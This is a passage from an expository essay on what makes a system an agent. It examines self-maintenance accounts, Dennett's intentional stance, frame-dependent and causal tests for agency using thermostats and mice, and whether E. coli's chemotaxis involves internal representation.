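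The bacterium meets all three conditions because its metabolism influences how it swims, and where it swims affects whether its metabolism can continue. Under the full definition, a system is an agent "for a particular coupling" with its environment, so the same cell can be an agent when it swims but not when water seeps through its membrane.

### How self-maintenance gives rise to norms

Barandiaran and colleagues also describe a kind of organisation that would produce all three conditions for agency, because a list of conditions does not show how anything comes to satisfy them. This organisation is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated from the rest. The network needs certain conditions that depend on its environment. It is an agent if it alters the constraints on its interaction with the environment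 in a way that helps to maintain some of its own processes. Barandiaran and colleagues call such a network "autonomous", meaning that it produces both itself and the norms it follows, which is a much stronger sense of the word than freedom from outside control.

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates this with a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell. It runs on three reactions:

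- *A* → *B* + *W*
- *B* → *C* + *M*
- *C* + *F* → 2*A*

*F* is food from outside, *W* is waste, and *M* is a molecule that joins with others like it to form a membrane. One molecule of *A* combines with food as it goes round the cycle and becomes two, so the network replaces what it uses up. Without the membrane, *A*, *B* and *C* would drift apart and the reactions would stop.

Each part must now do something for the protocell to continue. *B* must produce *M* fast enough to replace the membrane molecules that decay, or the protocell will burst or disintegrate. The membrane must admit *F* slowly enough to avoid bursting but fast enough to keep the cycle going. These requirements follow from how the protocell's parts depend on one another, and nobody outside it chose them. The protocell can fail to meet them, whereas a planet cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The authors call this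 condition of constant risk *precariousness*, and they think it is why there are things an organism ought to do for its own sake, as well as things it in fact does.

So far the protocell has individuality and norms, but it does not act. It begins to act when its membrane regulates the intake of food and the release of waste. Moving towards food is a clearer case of action.

Self-maintenance alone does not make a system an agent. A tornado draws in energy, sustains its own pattern and has large effects on its surroundings. Bénard cells, the regular currents that form in a layer of liquid heated from below, do the same on a smaller scale. Barandiaran denies that either is an agent. A tornado can do nothing to stop itself from disappearing when the weather changes. The molecules in a Bénard cell all contribute in the same way, unlike the parts of a protocell. He admits that the line is not sharp,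 since a supercell thunderstorm has distinct parts that help to keep it going.

A protocell will fall apart without enough *M*, but it does not obviously follow that it ought to make more. The best reason to treat its continued existence as a *norm* is that self-maintenance also explains why its processes are there. *B* is present now because *B* and the other parts earlier did what kept the network going. Continued existence is therefore more than an outcome that an observer might find interesting. It gives a standard for success and failure, which is all that a definition of minimal agency needs, though it does not show that the protocell's survival is good in any further sense.

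In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces this idea of norms from Jonas through a 2002 paper by Andreas Weber and Francisco Varela to Di Paolo, and finds a "problematic ambiguity" in how its defenders define value and norms. One difficulty is that survival seems all or nothing, but Barandiaran and colleagues also want norms that a system can meet to varying degrees. A bacterium that has enough food to survive for now still swims towards more. They answer that a threat can also be a less immediate tension or imbalance, which the system corrects to avoid more direct threats later.

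*A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that it is too permissive to treat persistence and a tendency to return to a preferred state as sufficient for agency, and names the 2009 paper as a recent example of this approach. The objection is right about persistence. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl after a push, and an observer could call the bottom its preferred state. But the marble does not meet the 2009 definition, because it neither produces itself nor changes the conditions of its interaction with the bowl. The objection therefore has more force against looser versions of the view.

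This definition differs most from the four-part one in not requiring internal representation. Its terms are processes, dependence, constraints and maintenance, and a system can satisfy it without having any inner state that stands for something else. The authors note that the bacterium *E. coli* has no access to its own movements through space and senses only the rising or falling intensity of a chemical. A scientist sees it climb a gradient, but it does not need to represent the gradient or itself to count as an agent.

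### Robots, self-sacrifice and learned goals

By this standard, present-day robots are not agents. Barandiaran and colleagues state that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for example by optimising a function someone else has fixed, should not even serve as a model of agency. Barandiaran adds that robots depend on humans for their design and continued existence. A robot vacuum cleaner can return to its dock to recharge, but its motor and casing do not decay when the battery is flat, and they can work again after a year in a cupboard. The parts of a cell cannot survive without the activity of the whole cell.

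*Transforming Agency* (2024) applies the same three conditions to large language models and concludes that the models do not meet individuality or normativity and only partly meet interactional asymmetry. One reason is that GPT-3, as the paper describes it, keeps the same parameters while in use, so its activity does not rebuild or endanger the system that produces it.

On this account, being alive is enough for agency, at least where the organism has to regulate its interactions, but it is not required. The processes in a self-maintaining network could also be patterns of brain activity, loops of perception and movement, or social habits, rather than chemical reactions. A robot could therefore be an agent if its patterns of behaviour maintained themselves in the right way, even if its metal body did not maintain itself.

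Barandiaran and colleagues also use this broader notion of self-maintenance to explain how people can act against their own survival. A smoker clearly acts, though smoking does not help to keep the smoker alive. They reply that behaviour can maintain habits, coherent behaviour or psychological stability, and not only the body. Smoking fits this account well because each cigarette strengthens the habit that leads to the next one, and the habit is precarious in its own way, since it would fade without exercise. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama, 2025) develops the idea by treating goals as temporary attractors, states towards which an organism's loops of sensing and moving tend for a while. These goals connect, as means and ends, to the maintenance of the whole sensorimotor organisation, so a person can have many goals that are not means to biological survival.

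The reply is less convincing in the case of someone who drowns while trying to save a stranger. Drowning ends the rescuer's habits and psychological stability as well as their metabolism. If keeping a coherent character until the last moment is enough for self-maintenance, it is hard to think of a deliberate action that would *not* count, and the condition excludes little. It would be better to drop the claim that every action helps to maintain the agent. Self-maintenance would then explain how agents with goals arose, and some of those agents could adopt goals that conflict with it.

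Goals learned from other people raise a different problem, because the agent did not generate them. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that some norms, such as social ones, do not originate entirely within the individual, but argue that the individual still internalises the norm, acts on it, and succeeds or fails. The outcome then affects the individual, for instance by changing a socially constructed identity. A child who learns not to push into a queue did not invent the rule, but now faces consequences for breaking it.

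But consequences alone cannot make the difference. A vacuum cleaner that cleans badly also faces a consequence, because its owner may throw it away. The authors can answer that the machine was never a self-maintaining individual, so there was no individual to internalise the norm. That answer depends mostly on the individuality condition, and they leave open how a system becomes responsive to a norm that it got from elsewhere.

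They also ask what status reflexes have, but do not answer. Blinking protects the eye and so helps to maintain the organism, but a fairly separate mechanism produces it. The authors want the agent as a whole to regulate its interactions, and they doubt that a subsystem with a fixed rule can respond to the norms of the whole.

### Agency when regulation fails

The wording of the 2009 definition makes it hard to explain how an agent can fail. It requires a system to alter its interaction with the environment in a way that "contributes to the maintenance" of some of its processes. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that usually signals food but is now concentrated enough to harm it. On a strict reading, the bacterium is not acting, because this movement does not contribute to that maintenance. Yet the normativity condition was supposed to allow agents to fail.

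In *Agency at the Interface*, Horibe and Suzuki (2025) give an account in which a system can keep failing and still be an agent. They start with the system's microscopic state, such as the positions and reactions of its molecules. The system itself compresses this detail into a few large-scale variables, a process they call *internal coarse-graining*. In a bacterium, for example, the level of one signalling protein summarises many molecular events. These variables then limit what the parts do, as when the protein level controls how the bacterium's flagella turn. Horibe and Suzuki call this *downward causation*, by which they mean a constraint that the organisation of the whole places on its parts, not a new physical force.

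The loop also lets a system anticipate. *E. coli* turns down its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a loss of oxygen. Horibe and Suzuki call the difference between a system's anticipated state and its actual state the *internal gap*. A healthy agent uses this gap to correct itself. In chronic fatigue syndrome, on their account, the body anticipates a demand for energy but cannot make the adjustments needed to meet it. In an anxiety disorder, a person keeps predicting threats despite repeated evidence against them. Regulation fails in both cases, but the system is still trying to regulate something. A stone rolling downhill anticipates nothing, so it cannot fail in this way. This account improves on the 2009 wording because it makes agency depend on the attempt to regulate rather than on success.

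Horibe and Suzuki add an *external gap* between the dynamics a system generates for itself and the model an observer uses to describe it. They then place systems on a spectrum of agency. A Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine with spinning weights, has downward causation but compresses no information. Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors connect directly to their motors, look purposeful but have neither half of the loop. Deep learning systems have both halves, but Horibe and Suzuki deny them agency because designers chose the objectives that shaped them. A bacterium has minimal agency, and humans have the most.

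The external gap is much less helpful than the internal one. They say that the chemical network that steers *E. coli* is mathematically equivalent to an optimal model of navigation, so here there seems to be no gap. They reply that a match at one time is not decisive and that one has to see whether the system reorganises itself when conditions change. However, their main biological examples of reorganisation are evolutionary. Bacteria weakened the link between temperature and oxygen after experimenters reversed it, and some light-receptor genes lost their function in a line of fruit flies bred in darkness for 1,400 generations. These changes took place over generations rather than within a single bacterium or fly. On this account, the real difference between the bacterium and the deep learning system is where their goals come from, which is the normativity condition of 2009 again.

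### A boundary between levels

The 2009 account explains why an agent has norms better than it explains how an action begins. An arm movement comes from activity in motor neurons, which comes from activity in the motor cortex, which has earlier causes, and no point in this chain stands out as the start. In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) look for the start at a different level of the system.

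In philosophy, one property supervenes on another if it cannot change unless the other does. For example, the average height of a class cannot change unless the pupils or their heights do. Supervenience makes it hard for the higher-level property, the one that supervenes, to cause anything by itself. Suppose the lower-level state *x* fixes the higher-level state *X* through some function, so that *X* = *b*(*x*). We can then replace *X* with *b*(*x*) in any law for *x*. The law now depends only on *x*, so everything that happens is due to the lower level.

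To avoid this, Ohmura and colleagues add something that *x* does not fix. In their model, the higher level contains several functions, such as neural networks, whose connection strengths and activity belong to *x*. It also contains a sequence of symbols, *c*, that combines the functions into equations. For example, *c* might specify *X*<sub>1</sub>*X*<sub>2</sub> = *X*<sub>2</sub>*X*<sub>1</sub>, which means that applying the two networks in either order must give the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, *e*. Leaving out the other variables, the system follows two laws:

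- *x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *f*(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>, *e*<sub>*t*</sub>), where *e* depends on both *x* and *c*
- *c*<sub>*T*+1</sub> = *P*(*c*<sub>*T*</sub>)

The law *f* adjusts the lower level until the error is close to zero and the system settles down. The law *P* sometimes changes the equation, so the error reappears and the system starts to move again, which is how an action begins. In this account, *P* has the role of the "I".

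Unlike the 2009 account, this one places the most important boundary between levels inside the agent rather than between the agent and its environment. The body and the environment both belong to the lower level. It also drops the requirement of self-maintenance. Ohmura and colleagues nevertheless claim to meet all three conditions, because the "I" exists within the system, the higher level sets equations that the lower level cannot alter, and the system can generate targets for its own feedback control.

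The claim about norms is the weakest. The authors admit that it is not yet clear how a system could determine "meaningful" goals internally, which is what precarious self-maintenance was meant to explain. Nothing in the model makes it matter to the system which equation it satisfies. The independence of the higher level is also less striking than it first appears. The sequence *c* has to be stored physically, and it is independent of *x* because the model does not count that store as part of *x*. The model shows that one part of a machine can set targets for another by a rule of its own, but it is less clear that this amounts to a higher level acting on a lower one.

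Ohmura and colleagues also describe McGregor's 2016 criticism that the 2009 definition is hard to formalise mathematically. McGregor proposed interpreting systems from the outside, as if they had beliefs and goals, without explaining how their actions begin. Self-maintenance would then no longer decide whether a system is an agent.

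## Agency as relative to an observer

McGregor's idea of interpreting systems from the outside builds on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. The *design stance* ignores those details and assumes the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but predicting what it will do when full of liquid helium requires some physics. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

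Dennett calls anything whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in detail an "intentional system", and holds that being such a system is all there is to having beliefs and desires. On this view, a system is an agent if treating it as having beliefs and goals predicts it well. The predictor should normally attribute only beliefs that are true, matter to the system's interests and are available to it from experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie or an illusion. Desires start from a basic list, including survival, food and comfort, and extend to whatever the system believes will help it get those things.

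The strategy works on people almost all the time, and Dennett also applies it to mammals, clams and chess computers. In a typical chess position, many moves are legal but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, so assuming that the computer wants to win rules out most legal moves. The blog post *The Intentional Stance* (2014) suggests that it may be more productive to think of the computer as designed to simulate a chess player. But predicting a simulated player still requires working out what someone who wanted to win would do, so this seems to be the same strategy.

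Dennett uses the example of a lectern to explain why the definition does not include everything. A lectern behaves just as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. But describing it this way gives us no new predictions, because we already knew that it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit.

A thermostat is a harder case, because the intentional stance does predict its behavior. Dennett accepts it as an intentional system, though a "degenerate" one with about half a dozen beliefs. Even these are barely about temperature, because the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different devices. Suppose an engineer gives it a visual sensor that detects shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its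 own fuel. Far fewer other jobs would then suit its inner states, so it would be more natural to say that they are about heating this room. Dennett thinks there is no "magic moment" in this process at which the thermostat becomes a real believer.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, the "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers them all. These behaviors have something in common only if we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A thermostat seems to fail this test because the bending of one metal strip explains everything it does. The test also helps explain Shoham's complaint that we gain nothing by calling a light switch a cooperative agent.

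### Are the patterns real?

If agency depends on the success of a predictive strategy, it may look like a fiction used by observers who cannot predict behaviour from physics alone. Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians intelligent enough to predict every human movement from the behaviour of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance to predict us than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat, so it seems that we would not be believers from their point of view.

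Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But many other movements, by other people, would also have placed the order and had the same effect on the market. Anyone who does not see what these movements have in common has missed a real pattern, however accurate their predictions.

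In another example, a Martian and a human compete to predict what will follow a phone call. Mrs Gardner's husband is bringing his boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate details such as the braking that prevents a collision five miles away. To a Martian without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic.

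Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that its success or failure is "perfectly objective". *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* summarises his later view, in *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), as grounding patterns in data compressibility. Roughly, data contain a pattern if there is a shorter way to convey them than listing every item. "She is bringing the order forward because she expects the price to rise" is much shorter than a list of muscle movements, whether or not anybody says it.

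This is a good answer to the charge of fiction, but it implies that if two interpretations of a person predicted equally well, there would be no further fact about which was right. Dennett accepts this, but thinks such ties will hardly ever happen with people. He cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with code-breaking, in which a longer coded text makes it less likely that two unrelated solutions will both work. The answer also leaves open whether anything in the brain matches the pattern in behaviour. Dennett thinks a match is likely but unproven, whereas Davidson's theory of action requires that beliefs and desires cause what we do.

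### Agency as the observer's ignorance

The online essay *Agency is bugs and uncertainty* takes a more radical view, suggesting that agency is often "a manifestation of the observer's inability to explain and predict". A computer that behaves strangely seems to its user to have a mind of its own, but the programmer who wrote the code sees only a bug. Characters in a video game seem less like agents once a player has learned how they behave, and humans would seem like automatons to a being that could predict them perfectly.

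Dice and coins are unpredictable too, but few people think of them as agents. The essay replies that expecting random behaviour is still a prediction, as when we give each face of a die a one in six chance. The relevant kind of ignorance is *Knightian uncertainty*, in which an observer can't make any useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. This rules out dice, and probably the weather, for which forecasters can give fairly reliable odds.

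It does not help with agents that we understand. One commenter on the essay, who wrote a simulation of a robot that hunts for food, grants the robot limited agency despite knowing exactly how it works. Another became so good at a fighting game that playing against friends felt like playing against a computer. Then a stronger player complained that the commenter also played "like a robot". But the robot's programmer points out that these players were predictably *wrong*. Good players whose strategy we can follow do not seem robotic in the same way.

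The ignorance view also implies that people who reliably keep their promises become less like agents as their friends get to know them. Dennett holds the opposite view, that being able to predict people from what they believe and want counts in favour of their being agents. Ignorance is a better explanation of why people treat computers as agents, for example by swearing at them, than of what an agent is.

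### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system is an agent always depends on a reference frame. They start from the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues and split the one about norms in two, which gives four conditions: the system has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before judging whether a system meets each condition, and these four choices make up the frame. The argument needs only one of the choices to be arbitrary, because a different choice can then change the verdict on any system that meets the other three conditions.

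What counts as a thermostat's action depends on where an observer draws the system's boundary. If the boundary encloses only the metal strip and its electrical contact, the heater is part of the environment and the thermostat acts by closing a circuit. If it also encloses the heater, the system acts by releasing heat. If it also encloses the person who sets the dial, the system chooses its own temperature. Abel and colleagues take a similar example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person's stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what they are doing with it. They accept that one could describe this as choosing which system to ask about, so they do not rest their case on the boundary alone.

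**The source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its fall, whereas a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. The thermostat is in between, since cold air bends the strip but the strip switches on the heater. Abel and colleagues rely on a causal test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), whose result depends on which variables the causal model contains. A model that covers only the room, the thermostat and the heater contains no agent, but a model that also covers how people designed the thermostat does contain one.

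Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. A goal on which every outcome is equally good fits any behaviour. A working thermostat fits both the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees and the goal of keeping its own temperature-sensing strip at 20 degrees. If somebody puts a lamp under it, the strip stays warm while the room freezes, so the thermostat meets only the second goal. An observer needs some further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness, to decide which goals are meaningful.

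**Adaptation.** The thermostat adapts if any change in output in response to input counts as adaptation, but not if the rule linking input to output must itself change, because the thermostat always does the same thing at the same temperature.

An observer can therefore describe the thermostat as an agent by including its design process, treating the room's temperature as its goal, and counting any change in output. Another observer can agree about how the device works and still deny that it is an agent.

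### A causal test for agents

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe only by accident. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

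The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese when it does not slip and the cheese is on the right, or when it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probability of getting the cheese is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. If the mouse goes left, the probability is 0.3.

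An experimenter now changes the ice, the location of the cheese, or both, and lets the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials:

| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if the mouse goes right | Chance of cheese if it goes left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
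| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

If the mouse's choices follow the last column, its policy depends on what its actions bring about. Further experiments can identify its goal. If the experimenter makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. If instead the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to the location of the cheese as well, so it had been adjusting because of what its choice could achieve. Under this test, the mouse's choice is a decision and the cheese is its goal.

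A thermostat fails the test because it cannot adjust when its actions have a different effect. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder still. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy et al., 2025) adopts a version of the causal definition and excludes thermostats for the same reason. But Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the air conditioner would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat *together with* its design process is an agent. This resembles Dretske's view that the thermostat's behaviour depends on the engineer's purposes. Kenton and colleagues' argument is awkward for inborn behaviour, because if a newly hatched turtle could not adjust when crawling towards the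 light took it away from the sea, the agent would be the turtle together with the evolution of its species, rather than the turtle alone.

Once a modeller has chosen the variables, anyone can check by experiment whether the mouse changes its policy. Kenton and colleagues also prove that their procedure labels every decision and goal correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best available policy and that experimenters can make the necessary changes.

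Experiments don't settle which variables a model should include, as Kenton and colleagues' thermometer example shows. A designer draws a blueprint, the blueprint determines how the thermometer turns out, and the thermometer gives correct or incorrect readings. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the label "decision" moves to the nearest remaining variable, the thermometer. If the modeller leaves out the readings instead, the blueprint is still the decision but the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues deny that these models contradict each other, since somebody did decide what kind of thermometer to make.

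*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes the more damaging criticism that the test's result depends on whether the modeller includes extra "mechanism" variables. These represent the rules behind the ordinary variables, such as how slippery the ice is. A modeller can describe essentially the same causal structure with or without them, but the test finds an agent only when they are present. The test can also miscount agents. When a person and a robot share one goal, which breaks one of the test's assumptions, it treats all their decisions as those of a single agent.

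### Formal versions of the intentional stance

Dennett never defined exactly what it means for beliefs and goals to fit a system's behaviour. In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a definition based on compression, in which a system is an agent if an observer can describe its behaviour more briefly by assuming that it pursues an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no choice is too short to compress. They add that the definition depends only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe may count as an agent.

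McGregor's 2016 proposal began another programme, the study of "as-if" agency, which leaves open whether a *true* agent needs anything more. At first it concerned only outward behaviour. In 2021, Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and McGregor extended it to inner states and required that the beliefs an observer attributes to a system stay consistent over time. After new evidence, the system's state must represent the beliefs that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, would produce from the earlier ones. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) added goals. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. An observer can interpret a system as solving one if its states can be read as consistent beliefs about the hidden state and its actions are best given those beliefs.

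In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) look for all the ways a system can be interpreted. They imagine a theorist who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist describes an imaginary environment that includes a success signal the system can't see. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment, the theorist may interpret it as believing it is there and having that success as its goal. The imaginary environment doesn't have to resemble the real one.

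McGregor and colleagues prove that every system allows such an interpretation, though it may be trivial. They also prove that there is an environment in which a system's behaviour is the only best one if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that it never responds at random. A deterministic system qualifies because we can define an environment in which any departure from its actual behaviour permanently rules out success. The lectern's supposed desire to stay put is constructed in the same way. A random system does not qualify, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic ones that would each do equally well. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), gives the full mathematics.

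They also find that attributed beliefs and goals are hard to separate. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on its first step. If it succeeds, it enters environment X, and if it fails, it enters environment Y. It can't tell X from Y, and to succeed on its next step it needs action A in X but action B in Y. If its goal is to succeed at least once, it should always choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An outside observer would put the chance of X at 90%, but the system behaves as if it were certain of Y. Its behaviour fits a belief that depends on its goal as well as on the evidence.

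These results show precisely how little one can infer from behaviour alone. As Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. One can interpret a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees and believing that the heater warms it. One can equally interpret it as wanting the room as far from 20 degrees as possible and believing that the room cools when the heater is on and warms when it is off. Dennett's rule that beliefs should mostly be true excludes the second interpretation, but the formal framework contains no such rule. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not yet determine which interpretations are better or more natural, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that adding limits on memory and computation may help, since real agents have such limits.

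### Who makes the observer an agent?

If a system is an agent only relative to an observer, and observers are agents, then each observer seems to need another observer. Barandiaran and colleagues raised this objection about boundaries.

Dennett's view largely escapes the regress because it requires only that the intentional stance would succeed if someone adopted it. Sugar is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Similarly, a person alone on an island is an agent because an observer who attributed beliefs and goals to them would be able to predict what they do. In Dennett's words, the patterns must be there "whether or not we care to see them".

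Dennett also argues that observers can't avoid taking the stance towards themselves. The Martians might fail to see us as agents, but if they observe, theorise and make predictions, they must treat themselves as having beliefs and aims. This is less helpful as a reply to the regress, because it shows that observers have to regard themselves as agents but not that they are right to do so.

Abel and colleagues have a simpler reply, because their reference frame is a set of choices rather than a person. A model can use a list of variables without the list being an agent. Somebody usually makes the list, but the result of the causal test does not depend on who made it.

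The regress is a serious problem for the ignorance view, because only an actual observer can be ignorant. If nobody else is watching, a person's agency would have to come from their own failure to predict themselves. The essay's author more or less accepts this, and expects that with full insight into their own mind they would attribute much less agency to themselves. (Whether such insight is possible is a separate question.)

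### The comparison with velocity

Something can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h on a train travelling at 100 km/h is moving at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Neither figure is more correct, but that doesn't make velocity a fiction. Once we choose a frame, the passenger has only one velocity, and a simple rule converts it into the velocity in another frame. Observers in both frames also agree about some things, such as whether the passenger reaches the next carriage.

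Kagan and colleagues object that relative agency would belong to the perspective and not to the system. The comparison with velocity answers this, because a passenger's velocity is a relation between the passenger and the track, not a property of either alone. The comparison also fits the causal test well. Once the variables are fixed, experiments decide whether something is an agent, subject to the test's assumptions. There is also a rough rule for converting between sets of variables. If a decision is left out, its label passes to the variables it directly affects. Observers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent can still agree that it will cool the room when connected to an air conditioner.

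The comparison with velocity fits adaptation much less well. Observers on the train and beside the track measure the same quantity from different frames, but people who disagree about whether a fixed rule can "adapt" are using the word in different senses, like people who disagree about whether a large hill is a mountain. Abel and colleagues are right that we have to settle what counts as adaptation before we can look for it, but this is true of most words and doesn't make adaptation relative in the way that velocity is. They have not yet precisely defined a reference frame, which would help to separate the choice of a frame from the choice of a definition.

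Some frames for agency are also better than others. The train and the track are equally good frames for describing steady motion, but treating the lectern as an agent yields no new predictions. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could guide the choice of frame, though they do not defend a particular principle. If it can, whether something counts as an agent is arbitrary only where rival frames predict or explain equally well.

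An observer can rule out fewer possible goals for a thermostat than for a mouse. The thermostat's behaviour can't show whether its goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees or to avoid that temperature, because it responds in the same way whatever its heater does. The mouse changes its behaviour when the ice or the cheese changes, and each change rules out some of the goals the observer might have attributed to it.

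## Does an agent need internal representations?

The mouse in Kenton and colleagues' example changes direction when the floor becomes more slippery, so it is natural to say that it knows something about the floor. The four-part definition requires every agent to hold such knowledge in internal representations, but Barandiaran and colleagues do not require them. Which view is right depends partly on what it takes for an inner state to count as a representation.

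### What makes a state a representation

A state can only represent something if it carries information about it, meaning that the state varies with the thing. This is not enough. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about the tree's age, but the tree does nothing with that information. A representation must also guide what the system does, and do so because of the information it carries. (Dretske's account of when a movement is an agent's own makes the same demand.)

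To count as a representation, a state must also be capable of being wrong. A fuel gauge that reads full when the tank is empty is wrong because its function is to show how much fuel there is. Tree rings have no such function, so an unusual pattern is not a mistake. Anyone defining representation therefore has to explain where the function comes from, whether a designer, evolution or learning.

A stricter test is whether the state can guide behavior when the thing it represents is absent. Russell and Norvig's driver passes, because the driver keeps track of the car in the next lane without looking in the mirror. A thermostat's metal strip fails, because it stays bent only while the air around it is cold. The state only has to be capable of guiding behavior in the thing's absence, since someone looking at a cup surely represents it even though it is in plain view. That person passes the test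 if the state could still guide their hand after the lights went out.

### The memory of a bacterium

*E. coli* is about two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) long and swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella, each with its own motor. When the motors all turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When some of the motors reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, which points it in a new direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope. The average run lasted 0.86 seconds and the average tumble 0.14 seconds. The cells swam at about 14 micrometres per second, so a typical run covered about six body lengths, and they turned by 68 degrees on average between runs.

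The cell cannot steer, so it climbs a food gradient by tumbling less often while conditions are improving, which makes its runs towards food last longer. To do this, it has to compare current conditions with recent ones.

Receptors in the cell's membrane detect the current level of food. When a food molecule, such as the amino acid aspartate, binds to a receptor, an enzyme inside the cell becomes less active. That enzyme normally activates a small protein, CheY, which travels to the motors and makes them reverse. More food therefore means less active CheY and fewer tumbles. If this were the whole mechanism, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble and would swim past the best spot.

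A slower process gives the cell a short memory. Other enzymes add small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors or remove them. The tags make the receptors more active, which cancels out the effect of food that has been there for a while. The number of tags follows the concentration of food with a delay, so the receptors' activity depends on how the current concentration compares with the recent one. In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg gave cells brief pulses of attractant and measured how the motors responded. They found that a cell in effect compares the concentration over the last second with the concentration over the three seconds before it. A much longer memory would help little, because collisions with water molecules turn a swimming cell by about 90 degrees in ten seconds.

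The number of tags passes the first two tests because it carries information about the recent concentration and guides the swimming. Mutant cells that cannot add tags hardly ever tumble, and mutants that cannot remove them tumble almost constantly.

It is less clear whether the tags can be *wrong*. Also in 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland suddenly moved bacteria into a stronger, uniform solution of attractant. The cells swam smoothly for a while, as if they were climbing a gradient, though there was none. Their inner state was correct if it meant "the concentration has risen", but mistaken if it meant "this is a good direction". The mechanism presumably evolved because rising concentrations usually do indicate a good direction, which favours the second reading, but the behaviour fits both.

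The tags also function briefly in the absence of what they represent, since they last a few seconds longer than the concentration that produced them. But the cell can only use them for comparison with the present, so it cannot return to a patch of food it left a minute ago.

In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth, who researches agency, says that biologists always describe *E. coli* as keeping an internal model of the world and using it to make decisions, but actually model the cell as a simple dynamical system. This shows that one can predict the cell's behavior without mentioning representation. The biologists' description could still be correct, because a quantity in an equation can also be a representation.

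On a generous reading, the methyl groups on *E. coli*'s receptors represent the recent past, so the bacterium is a poor counterexample to the four-part definition. It still has no world model, because nothing in this mechanism predicts what would happen if the cell tumbled now. But if a few methyl groups are enough to count as a representation, the representation requirement excludes very little.

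### Robots and trees

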